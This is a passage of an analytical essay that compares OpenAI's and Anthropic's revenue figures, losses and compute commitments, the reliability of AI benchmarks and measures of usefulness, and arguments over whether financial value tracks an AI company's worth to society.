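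The explanation is plausible, but if OpenAI's partners take a cut similar to that of Anthropic's partners, it cannot account for the whole gap. Reuters calculated that Anthropic pays cloud partners about 16% of what it earns through them. At that rate, partner sales would have to total $125 billion to produce a $20 billion gap, far more than the entire $70 billion. So either OpenAI's partners keep a much larger share, or OpenAI leaves out some partner sales. Reuters supports the second possibility, reporting that OpenAI does not include sales through cloud partners, while Mills says that OpenAI books its share of some of those sales.

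The way sales through cloud partners are counted affects which company looks larger. In the third quarter, Anthropic reported $17.0 billion of revenue and OpenAI reported $10 billion. About half of Anthropic's revenue last year came through cloud partners. If that still holds, deducting the partners' 16% share of those sales would leave Anthropic with $15.6 billion, still well ahead of OpenAI. Excluding partner sales entirely would leave it with about $8.5 billion, less than OpenAI.

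Later figures support the $50 billion run rate. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reports that revenue rose nearly 50% from the previous quarter. A $50 billion run rate means about $4.2 billion in September, which leaves $5.8 billion of the quarter's $10 billion for July and August together, a reasonable pattern for a company growing that fast. But extrapolating September's growth into the autumn would have badly overestimated revenue. OpenAI's run rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026), and its performance for the quarter was nearly 20% below its own projections.

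Revenue is also a poor guide to whether OpenAI is close to making a profit. Its adjusted losses widened in the third quarter even as sales jumped (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*).

Share prices fell in response to the revision, even though OpenAI's customers had not paid any less than before. Wheatley reports that on 8 October shares in the data-centre company CoreWeave fell 8% and shares in Oracle, which has large contracts with OpenAI, fell 5.5%. Investors may still have had reason to sell, because some had presumably relied on the higher figure to judge whether OpenAI could pay its suppliers.

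### Anthropic's revenue and operating profit

Anthropic's prospectus gives outsiders a much fuller view. Revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Prokerala's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). American rules require an independent accountant to audit annual figures like these in a prospectus. The 2026 figures are interim and, Rijo notes, unaudited.

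Operating profit is revenue minus the costs of running the business, before interest, tax and gains or losses on financial contracts. The table uses the figures that Rijo, Nolan and Parekh report. The first-quarter figures are the first-half figures minus the second-quarter figures, and the first-quarter adjusted margin is approximate.

| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
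| Revenue | $4.73 billion | $11.56 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Operating profit | −$1.67 billion | $0.97 billion | −$0.57 billion |
| Operating margin | −35% | 8% | −3% |
| Adjusted operating margin | −12% | 19% | 15% |

Anthropic's revenue rose 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. The 47% may overstate how fast sales grew over the summer. Reuters reported that annualized revenue passed $65 billion in July. If that figure was July's sales times twelve, sales were $5.4 billion in July and averaged about $5.8 billion a month in August and September. Most of the increase over the second quarter would then have happened by the end of July.

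Anthropic blames the third-quarter loss mainly on $5.0 billion of compute bought at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts, and on $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. A modest reduction in either would have turned the loss into an operating profit. If the short-notice compute had cost a fifth less, that profit would have been about $430 million.

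Anthropic's adjusted margin leaves out the donation charges and the shares employees receive as pay. Leaving out the donations is defensible if they will not recur at that size. Leaving out share-based pay is harder to justify, because a company that stopped giving shares would have to pay employees more in cash. Share-based pay came to roughly $1.1 billion in the third quarter, based on the filed figures. Because Anthropic chooses what to exclude, its adjusted margin is more reliable for tracking the company over time than for comparing it with OpenAI's adjusted losses.

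### The $80 billion loss

Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, about five times its revenue. Almost all of the loss came from convertible notes.

Suppose an investor lends a company called Fennel $10 million through a note that converts into 10 million shares, worth $1 each at the time. If the shares rise to $5, the investor can claim shares worth $50 million. Fennel's accounts then show a debt of $50 million instead of $10 million, and Fennel records the extra $40 million as a loss, even though it hasn't paid anyone. When the note converts, the debt disappears and the investor owns shares instead.

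Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*, attributes $72.4 billion of the loss to changes of this kind. Removing that sum leaves a loss of about $8.4 billion. Parekh identifies another $8.8 billion of paper losses on agreements to sell such notes. Without these two charges, Anthropic would have made a net profit of about $400 million.

The loss reflects a real cost to shareholders of raising money early. Fennel's existing owners gave up shares now worth $50 million for $10 million, and they would be richer if Fennel had waited and sold the shares at $5. But the loss doesn't affect the company's ability to pay its bills, and it is a misleading measure of how the business is doing because it grows as investors become more optimistic. Anthropic lost another $23.3 billion in the third quarter, mostly for the same reason. Mowshowitz regards the notes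 as already converted in practice, so these charges should fade.

### Cash now and commitments later

Most of these arguments don't apply to cash flow, which tracks money that came in or went out. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion and the company spent $482 million on buildings and equipment, according to Tully. That left about $3.45 billion of free cash flow. In the first half of 2025, its operations had used $1.5 billion. Since Anthropic was no longer burning cash, it had no meaningful burn multiple.

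Cash flow can also look good because some bills are not due until later. The prospectus lists very large commitments to buy computing capacity, and reports of their size vary because they include different items.

| Amount | What it includes |
|---|---|
| $276.2 billion | Minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft for cloud services |
| $441 billion | The 70% of seven infrastructure contracts, worth $630 billion in all, that Anthropic cannot cancel |
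| $475 billion | Future purchases of cloud computing, without equipment leases |
| About $750 billion | Those purchases plus leases of computing chips |
| About $800 billion | The sums in the October filing for each computing partner, including $161 billion of leases on Google-designed chips through Broadcom |
| $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases in the November filing, including those signed after 30 September |

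*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the first amount, Tully the second, Herrera and Kahn the third and fourth, Parekh the fifth and Rijo the last. The $441 billion figure is the best of these for estimating what Anthropic would owe if demand collapsed, though it covers only the contracts in the October filing. The $895.4 billion figure, the company's own total, is the best guide to what Anthropic plans to spend, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure.

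Rijo says the payments stretch over about two decades, an average of roughly $45 billion a year. Third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $68 billion, so the average annual payment would take about two thirds of it. The actual schedule is uneven, and the Broadcom leases alone come to about $32 billion a year for five years. Anthropic had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, before its listing.

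Anthropic has promised its suppliers about $83 for every dollar its customers had promised it in June. This ratio overstates the risk, because customers without contracts may well keep buying and, as Sean points out, Anthropic pays only as suppliers deliver the capacity. Refusing to commit would also be expensive, as the $5.0 billion of short-notice compute showed. But the promises mean Anthropic has to keep growing, and Herrera and Kahn quote its own warning that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet them.

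### What an audit settles

An auditor tests a company's records against contracts, invoices and bank statements, and gives an opinion on whether the accounts follow accounting rules. The audit largely settles whether customers owed the money, whether the company recorded it in the right year, and whether revenue includes contracts that had not started. OpenAI's figures have reached the public through investor presentations and anonymous sources, so outsiders can't yet check them this way.

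However, audited accounts would not have prevented the dispute over OpenAI's revenue. Mills notes that both companies follow American accounting rules but count partner sales differently. A reader comparing them has to find the note on partner sales in each set of accounts and put both revenue figures on the same basis. Net revenue retention, run-rate revenue and adjusted margins are usually not part of the audited statements, so an audit does little to verify them even when they appear in the same prospectus.

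Like valuations, audited revenue cannot be used to rank Google DeepMind or Meta's AI work separately, because Alphabet and Meta combine AI revenue with advertising and other sales.

An auditor also can't confirm that customers will stay or that they got their money's worth. If a business pays Anthropic $1 million for software that its staff then abandon, the accounts correctly show $1 million of revenue. The first sign of trouble would be lower usage in a later quarter, and by then Anthropic might already have reserved years of computing capacity to serve that customer.

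## Technical capability and usefulness

AI companies also advertise how capable their models are and how much good the models do for users, but their accounts can't show either. Capability is easier to measure. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and an outsider with access to two models can test both on it. Outsiders can therefore use benchmarks to compare Google DeepMind's and Meta's models with everyone else's, even though neither company's AI business has a separate valuation or revenue figure.

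### How an index ranks developers

A single benchmark covers one kind of work, so rankings often rely on an index that combines several. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, publishes a widely followed one, the Intelligence Index. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 as a weighted average of nine tests, with knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each counting for a quarter.

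Suppose model A scores 70 in coding and 50 in the other three categories, while model B scores 50 in coding and 56 in the others. A's index score is 55 and B's is 54.5, so A ranks higher, but a law firm that needs no code would do better with B. The tests are also mainly in English, so a developer whose model is unusually good at Arabic gets little credit for it.

Artificial Analysis has to convert some results before averaging them. In AA-Briefcase, which makes up 15% of the index, models work on simulated office projects. AI judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google grade the work, partly by picking the better of two submissions. The result is an Elo rating, the kind used in chess. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000, so a model that gains 90 Elo points gains 4.5 percentage points on this test and about 0.7 points on the index.

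Changing the tests in an index can change the ranking even when the models stay the same. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026. On 3 September, the software developer Willison (2026) quoted its first score on the Artificial Analysis index as 61, level with OpenAI's previous model and five points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The next day, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced a science test that had become too easy with two tests of office work, and Astra moved four points ahead of its predecessor. Artificial Analysis then changed the tests again, and by 9 September Astra and Fable 5.1 were tied at 53.

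Artificial Analysis had good reasons for these changes. It also doubled the weight of tests with private material to 40%, because developers can't train their models on questions they haven't seen. But the changes moved Astra five points relative to Fable 5.1 in less than a week. In July, only three points had separated first place from third. Anthropic had 60, OpenAI 59 and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI 57, followed by SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, at 54, and Z AI and Meta at 51 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

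The research institute Epoch AI publishes a rival index. The institute's *AI in math* reports that in September Astra led Fable 5.1 on this index by 166 to 164 overall, but trailed by 164 to 167 on software engineering. A lead of a few points is therefore weak evidence that one developer is ahead. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the gap between the top models was shrinking and that competition was shifting towards cost, reliability and usefulness.

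### Why benchmarks wear out

A benchmark stops being informative once the leading models get nearly everything right. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of mathematics problems that can take a specialist days. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. GPT-5 Pro later reached 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results, lists a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on a test that Epoch began later that month.

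The test is also small. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports 43 problems, two of which are public, and scores normally cover the other 41. Astra's 97.6% therefore corresponds to 40 solved problems and Fable 5.1's 87.8% to 36, so a lead of about ten points is a difference of four problems.

Some of the rise since GPT-5.4 Pro may come from corrections to the test. In June 2026, Epoch fixed 12 Tier 4 problems and removed 7 others. But even if GPT-5.4 Pro had deserved credit for all 12 and had solved none of the 7, it would have scored only 30 out of 41, or 73%.

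OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, and to their solutions. The scores do not suggest that this access gave its models an unfair advantage. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those Epoch had withheld, a difference that could be due to chance. Astra missed only one of the 48 problems, so it must have solved nearly all of those OpenAI had not seen.

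Epoch AI's next test, *FrontierMath Erdős* by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 problems that were still unsolved in August 2026 and requires proofs that a computer can check. Astra solved two of them (3%) on a budget of $300 per problem. There were no solutions to leak when the test began, but there will be as mathematicians and AI systems publish them. The selection was also subjective, because Epoch AI asked Bloom for his favourites among the problems he thought important and difficult.

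SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from open-source software projects, stopped being a useful benchmark before any model came close to 100%. For each problem, a model reads a report of a bug or a missing feature and changes the code, and automatic tests it can't see check whether the change works. The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026, when OpenAI stopped reporting results.

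OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the decision. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that an earlier OpenAI model often failed, and 82 of the problems (59.4%) had serious flaws. In one, the tests required a function named "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. The flawed problems make up 16% of the benchmark. A model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score 84%, so 80.9% was already close to the practical limit.

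Models could pass flawed tests if they had seen the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and all three could reproduce details of some problems or their original solutions. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem from its ID alone. A higher score could therefore reflect better programming ability or more exposure to the answers.

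Scores also depend on how the tester runs the model. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like puzzles, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserves the model's reasoning between steps, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the higher figure and states in a footnote that the settings better match real-world performance. Even if that is true, comparing this score with one that a rival achieved using the standard software would be unfair.

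### Tests closer to real work

Code that passes automatic tests may still be unusable. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI, had four maintainers of open-source projects review 296 AI-written solutions to SWE-bench problems. METR did not tell the maintainers, who decide which changes go into a project, whether a person or an AI had written the code. They accepted only 68% of the human solutions that the projects had adopted, so METR adjusted for their strictness. It still found that they would reject about half of the AI solutions that had passed the tests. Some of these didn't solve the problem or broke other code, and others worked but were badly written. The newest model in the study dates from 2025 and none could revise its work after feedback, so current models in normal use probably do better.

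Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a benchmark that tests whether maintainers would accept a solution. More than 20 open-source developers each spent over 40 hours per task and wrote criteria for code they would accept. For example, a request may mention a bug in one place when the same bug exists in another, and a thorough solution fixes both. A solution that fails an essential criterion scores zero. In the table, higher scores are better.

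| Model | Developer | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google DeepMind | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | Meta | 47.0% | 24.3% |
| SWE-2 | Cognition | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 43.9% | 19.3% |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 44.2% | 17.7% |

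The harder version separates the developers more clearly, with Anthropic's lead over Google DeepMind growing from 7 points to 19. Cognition has a conflict of interest because it sells a coding agent and ranks its own model here, but that model fell from third place to sixth. A bigger weakness is that maintainers don't read each solution. Artificial Analysis, which includes FrontierCode 2.0 in its index, applies the criteria with automatic tests and an AI judge.

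Benchmark scores also don't measure how long users wait. Claude Fable 5.2 led the Intelligence Index in November with a score of 65, but it averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task, according to *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026). That wait is fine for legal documents that can be processed overnight, but not for a customer who expects an answer while on the phone.

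### Usefulness and consumer surplus

A model's usefulness is what its users gain over their next best option, which might be a rival model, a colleague or doing the work themselves. Economists measure a buyer's gain as consumer surplus, the most the buyer would have paid minus the price.

Suppose a user would pay up to $20 to have a task done. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 and Astra had the same index score, but Fable 5.1 cost an average of $7.63 per task and Astra $3.26. If both do this task equally well, the user's surplus is $12.37 with Fable 5.1 and $16.74 with Astra. Astra adds only the $4.37 difference, because without it the user would have bought Fable 5.1.

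If users switch a million such tasks to Astra, they save $4.37 million and the two developers' combined revenue falls by the same amount. Revenue can also stay the same while usefulness changes. If the next best option were a freelancer who charged $19, Astra would save the user $15.74 per task, but OpenAI would still earn $3.26.

User counts give the same weight to a person who opens a chatbot once a month because it came with their phone as to one who relies on it all day. Market share, a company's fraction of all users or sales, falls when a rival grows, even if the company's own users benefit as much as before. Both measures can also miss people who use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A hospital that runs Moonshot's Kimi K3 on its own computers may never appear in Moonshot's sales or user numbers.

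One way to estimate consumer surplus is to ask people how much they would have to be paid to go without a product. In a 2025 article, the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson reported asking Americans whether they would give up generative AI for a month in return for various sums. Users valued it at $98 a month on average, which implied a surplus of about $97 billion for 2024. The largest sellers' American revenue from generative AI that year was about $7 billion. The estimate can't rank companies, though, because someone who wants $98 to give up every chatbot might give up any one of them for $2 and switch to another.

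Productivity trials measure the gain more directly. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks from their own projects. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. The models were much weaker than today's and the developers knew their projects unusually well, so the slowdown may no longer hold. But the trial is still a reason to distrust users' estimates of how much AI helps them, including what they say they would pay for it.

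Mathematicians have taken up AI quickly. Epoch AI found that 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using it in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. Because these users are experts, the increase is good evidence that AI helps them. However, some of the increase may come from greater willingness to admit using AI, and the figures don't show how much time anyone saved or which company deserves the credit.

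### When a more useful model is also more dangerous

GPT-6 Astra is more capable and useful than its predecessor, but also more dangerous. It scored 72.6% on a test of everyday computer tasks and took about 40 minutes per task, while the earlier model scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. OpenAI also says that Astra reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework, which sets out the safeguards that different capabilities require. The success rate in a test of turning recently discovered software flaws into working attacks rose from 5.5% to 39.0%. During the test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

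A higher success rate on a benchmark counts as progress whether a company uses the model to check its own software or a criminal uses it to break into someone else's. Consumer surplus has the same fault, because it includes the model's value to the criminal but not the victims' losses.

Suppose a model is worth $50 million a month more to its users than their next best option, but also creates a 1-in-100 chance each month of an attack that costs other people $10 billion. The expected harm is $100 million a month, twice the gain. If safeguards reduce the chance to 1 in 1,000 and cost users a tenth of their gain, the users gain $45 million a month and the expected harm falls to $10 million, so the model does more good than harm.

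At launch, OpenAI made Astra refuse to write working attacks, even for people who wanted them to test their own defences. It also warned that its safety checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. If Astra were judged on usefulness alone, these safeguards would only count against it.

The next best option matters for harm too, because releasing a model adds less risk if criminals could do the same damage with a rival's model. But every developer could make that argument about the others, and the total risk would still be high.

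The chance of an attack is also much harder to estimate than users' gains, which researchers can study with surveys and trials. In the example without safeguards, the model does more harm than good if the monthly chance of an attack is above 1 in 200, and few people could say with confidence whether a new model's risk is higher or lower than that.

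## The case for and against judging by financial value

Some economists argue that even people who own no shares should judge a company by the value it creates for its shareholders. Their case has four premises: customers pay only for what benefits them, market prices combine information that no single person has, managers need one clear goal, and governments can deal with harm to outsiders. If all four held for AI companies, their long-run value would be a good guide to their worth to society.

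### Customers pay for what benefits them

Suppose a law firm pays a developer $1 million a year for an AI system. The firm chose to buy it, so it presumably expects more than $1 million of benefit. If the developer spends $600,000 on chips, power and staff to serve the firm, its $400,000 profit is a low estimate of what the sale adds to the world, because it leaves out the benefit the law firm gets beyond the price it pays.

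That surplus may be far larger than the profit. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept about 2% of the value of their innovations since the late 1940s. Most of the rest went to consumers through lower prices.

The reasoning fails when a purchase affects someone other than the buyer and the seller. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 10 jobs, and one of them pays $20 for an AI agent that writes better applications. Her chances improve until the other 999 buy the agent too. Each applicant's chance is then back to 1 in 100, and together they have paid the AI company $20,000. Each purchase made sense to the buyer, but only the AI company has gained unless the employer now chooses better.

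Spending also depends on wealth. A hedge fund that pays $1 million for slightly faster analysis adds more to a developer's revenue than a clinic that uses the same model to find cancers but can afford only $10,000.

### Market prices collect information

Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that prices combine knowledge scattered among many people. Share prices can do this quickly. When the space shuttle Challenger exploded in January 1986, investors sold shares in its main contractors. By the end of the day, Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, had fallen about 12%, while the others had fallen about 3%. The official investigation took until June to report that a seal in a booster had failed.

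But Thiokol's share price had not signalled the danger beforehand. Investors didn't know that some of the company's engineers had argued against the launch the night before. The fall also reflected what Thiokol's shareholders stood to lose, not the loss of seven lives.

AI companies' share prices have the same limits. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors who believe the warning have a financial reason to discount the shares only for the damage that would reach shareholders. A trader who bet against the shares because they expected AI to kill everyone could never collect if they were right. A high share price is therefore weak evidence that investors think a company is safe.

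### One goal keeps managers accountable

Milton Friedman argued in a 1970 essay that executives work for the shareholders and should make as much money as possible while obeying the law and ordinary ethical customs. He thought an executive who spends the company's money on a social cause is in effect taxing other people and deciding how to spend the tax, although nobody elected them to do so.

Michael Jensen added a practical argument in 2001. A manager told to increase profit, employment and safety all at once has no rule for choosing when they conflict, and can excuse a failure on one by pointing to another. Jensen proposed a single goal, the long-run value of the whole company, including its debt. He distinguished this value from the current share price. Bolt (2026) takes a similar view of Anthropic in *Anthropic's Job Is to Build Better AI*, rejecting the "public good" as its job.

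Ben & Jerry's shows how a second goal can cause trouble. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that would protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling in Israeli-occupied territory, which led to boycotts. According to Fortune (2026), Unilever lost $20 billion to $26 billion of market value over the next few months, and several American states sold pension holdings in the company. Much of the fall probably had other causes, since Unilever warned of rising costs that same week and later made an unpopular takeover bid, but its shareholders still lost some money because of a decision they had not made.

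Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales replied to Friedman in 2017. They accept that managers should serve shareholders but deny that shareholders want only money. Friedman advised companies to earn as much as they can and let shareholders donate to whatever causes they like. This works if a donation can undo a company's harm as cheaply as the company could have prevented it. In their example, a shareholder who worries about mass shootings may do more good by getting Walmart to stop selling high-capacity gun magazines than by giving the extra dividends to a gun control campaign. Harm from AI can be even harder to undo, because no donation can get a dangerous model back once criminals have copied it.

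Hart and Zingales conclude that companies should maximise their shareholders' welfare, and that shareholders should vote on the main policies. Voting lets shareholders act on their concern for others at little cost to themselves. If a policy would add $88 billion to a company's value, someone who owns a millionth of the shares gives up only $88,000 by voting against it. But this remedy is hardly available at Anthropic, where public shareholders have very little say. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the company's status as a public benefit corporation lets its board consider outsiders on its own initiative.

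### Law and politics deal with the rest

Jensen conceded that maximising a company's value can harm society when there are externalities, and he left governments to deal with those. Regulation need not ruin an industry. The investor David Sacks accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that license drivers. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that plenty of industries thrive despite safety rules.

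Many of the rules that would make AI companies pay for harm to outsiders do not exist yet. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that AI was advancing too fast for the laws and social norms that restrain other companies whose activities affect outsiders. Companies also try to shape the rules they will have to follow. A share price therefore reflects harm to outsiders only as far as current law makes the company pay for it.

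### A gamble that suits shareholders

Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion can choose between two plans. The safe plan adds $100 billion to its value. The risky plan adds $200 billion but has a 1% chance of a disaster that wipes out the company and causes $50 trillion of harm to everyone else.

Under the risky plan, shareholders have a 99% chance of gaining $200 billion and a 1% chance of losing $1 trillion, so their expected gain is $188 billion ($198 billion minus $10 billion). The expected harm to others is $500 billion (1% of $50 trillion).

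| Average result | Safe plan | Risky plan |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | +$100 billion | +$188 billion |
| Everyone else | $0 | −$500 billion |
| Society as a whole | +$100 billion | −$312 billion |

Shareholders who care only about their average return prefer the risky plan if the chance of disaster is below about 1 in 12. Society as a whole does better with the safe plan if the chance is above about 1 in 500. Between those two thresholds, the risky plan raises the company's value more but is worse for society.

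The example assumes that shareholders bear none of the outside harm. In reality, many also own shares in other companies, and the harm could affect them personally, as it could anyone else. They would prefer the safe plan if they expected to bear more than 17.6% of the $50 trillion, because their part of the expected harm would then exceed the extra $88 billion.

It also assumes that customers gain nothing beyond what they pay. The risky plan would be better for society if it gave customers at least $412 billion more benefit than the safe one, which is quite possible. If the extra $100 billion of company value were only 2% of the total benefit, as in Nordhaus's estimate, other people would gain $4.9 trillion. But a larger disaster, or a safer way to get most of the same benefits a year later, could make the risky plan worse for society again. The company's value is the same in all these cases,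 so we can't use it to tell which plan is better for society.

Finally, the example treats the 1% as known and assumes that no rival would take the same gamble. If a rival did, choosing the safe plan would protect the public much less.

### What liability, insurance and regulation would change

Making the company pay for the damage has a limited effect on shareholders, because they can't lose more than their shares are worth. In the example, the disaster has already destroyed the company, so the victims would have nothing to claim and the risky plan would still be worth $188 billion to shareholders. Courts would have to make the company pay for the risk before such a disaster. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that they do this by adding punitive damages in cases over smaller AI accidents that could have been much worse.

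Compulsory insurance also charges the company in advance. A fair premium for $50 trillion of cover would be $500 billion, which would turn the shareholders' expected gain into a loss of $312 billion, equal to society's expected loss. Shareholders would be indifferent between the plans at $8.8 trillion of cover, with a premium of $88 billion, and any cover above that would change their choice.

Insurance works only if the insurer can tell which plan the company has chosen, since a company that pays the same premium for either plan has no reason to pick the safe one. The insurer must also be able to pay claims. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that even the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

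A regulator could instead ban the risky plan or require safeguards. Suppose a safeguard costs $50 billion and cuts the chance of disaster to 1 in 10,000. Shareholders would then expect to gain about $150 billion and others would expect to lose $5 billion, a better outcome for society than even the safe plan. Shareholders would not choose the safeguard themselves, because they expect $188 billion without it.

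If the regulator relies on fines, it has to collect them before any disaster. An inspector who catches half of all violations would need to fine the company more than $176 billion to make the risky plan less attractive than the safe one. The company would also have a reason to spend up to $88 billion lobbying against a ban.

### The "race to the top"

Amodei makes a separate case for commercial success as a means to safety. He thinks a developer has to be at the frontier to influence the rest of the industry.

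His argument, which he calls the "race to the top", assumes that other companies will build powerful AI whether or not Anthropic does. If a careful developer's products sell well, that shows its rivals that they can afford safeguards. Customers, employees and legislators can then ask why the other companies lack them. Anthropic also argued in 2023 that useful safety research requires frontier models, which commercial success helps pay for.

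This argument makes valuation a rough proxy for the mission, but it also makes almost any decision that raises revenue easier to justify. Thompson (2026) argues in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* that Anthropic's belief in its commitment to safety allows it to favour its business aggressively.

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, listed nine actions that made him question what kind of company Anthropic was. Amodei answered with a list of safety measures that had been commercially costly. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives both lists, and the table groups their main items by subject.

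| Subject | Amodei's examples | Calvin's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Support for SB 53, a Californian AI safety law, and for export controls | A draft federal bill that would override much of state law |
| Safeguards | Strict filters against biological weapons and a delay to the Mythos model | A new safety policy without the old unilateral commitments to slow or stop |
| Business | A dispute with the Department of War and no sales to companies based in China | $500 billion of compute deals and an in-house chip team |
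| Openness | Detailed reports on models and their risks | A letter to Congress that blamed hacking by Claude on misconfiguration |
| Resources | 5% of the company's shares for public causes | Heavy spending on speeding up AI research |

Amodei replied that the chips, compute deals and research spending were ordinary business and came before his call for the industry to slow down. He defended the new safety policy as necessary flexibility. He accepted that Anthropic could have better handled the letter, the draft bill and a comment that "you can't do safety from second place".

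Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War has probably had the clearest commercial cost. President Trump said in February that he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to permit uses such as mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The prospectus warns that other customers may now delay or avoid buying from the company.

Mowshowitz agrees that Amodei's examples came at substantial cost, though he thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to act as it did in several cases. The costs are good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up money for its principles, but much weaker evidence of a race to the top, which also requires other companies to change what they do.

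Some critics think Anthropic has made the AI race worse. Shaya Zarkesh led a research infrastructure team there and quit about three months before publishing an open letter, *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026). Zarkesh argues that Anthropic sped up AI development by advancing the frontier itself, giving Chinese developers better models to learn from, and putting pressure on OpenAI and Google. Zarkesh also sees a conflict of interest in how the company judges its rivals, because the more trustworthy they seem, the harder it is for Anthropic to justify racing them.

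In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about superintelligent AI, says he is unsure whether it can be right to build a dangerous technology because others would do it less safely. But he is confident that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary. Soares complains that when an interviewer asked Amodei whether AI could kill everyone, Amodei said the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high", although he has elsewhere put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%.

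Others don't think Anthropic is the safer competitor. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that many researchers he knows consider it "the most likely company to get everyone killed". The day before the listing, the Center for AI Safety, the research nonprofit behind *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), signed a public statement accusing Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute has nearly the opposite complaint, that Anthropic pays too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to the harm chatbots do now. The critics therefore disagree about what Anthropic should influence its rivals to do.

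### Telling influence from participation

The order of events gives some support to Amodei's argument. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. But the British government had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. Dubach points out in *Two Anthropics* that shared pressure from regulators could explain why the companies' frameworks are similar.

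Better evidence would be a rival adopting a safeguard that no government had asked for, soon after Anthropic did, and internal documents showing that Anthropic's example was the reason. Access for independent evaluators may be such a case. In October 2026 Anthropic gave METR staff access similar to its own employees', and about a month later OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups, including METR. Amodei's argument predicts this kind of quick response, although OpenAI may already have been negotiating.

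OpenAI relaxed its rules in one important way before Anthropic did, which doesn't fit the idea that Anthropic sets the standard for the industry and rivals relax their rules when it does. In April 2025, OpenAI gave itself permission to adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable ones. Anthropic dropped its own unilateral commitments in 2026. Competition could have pushed both companies in the same direction.

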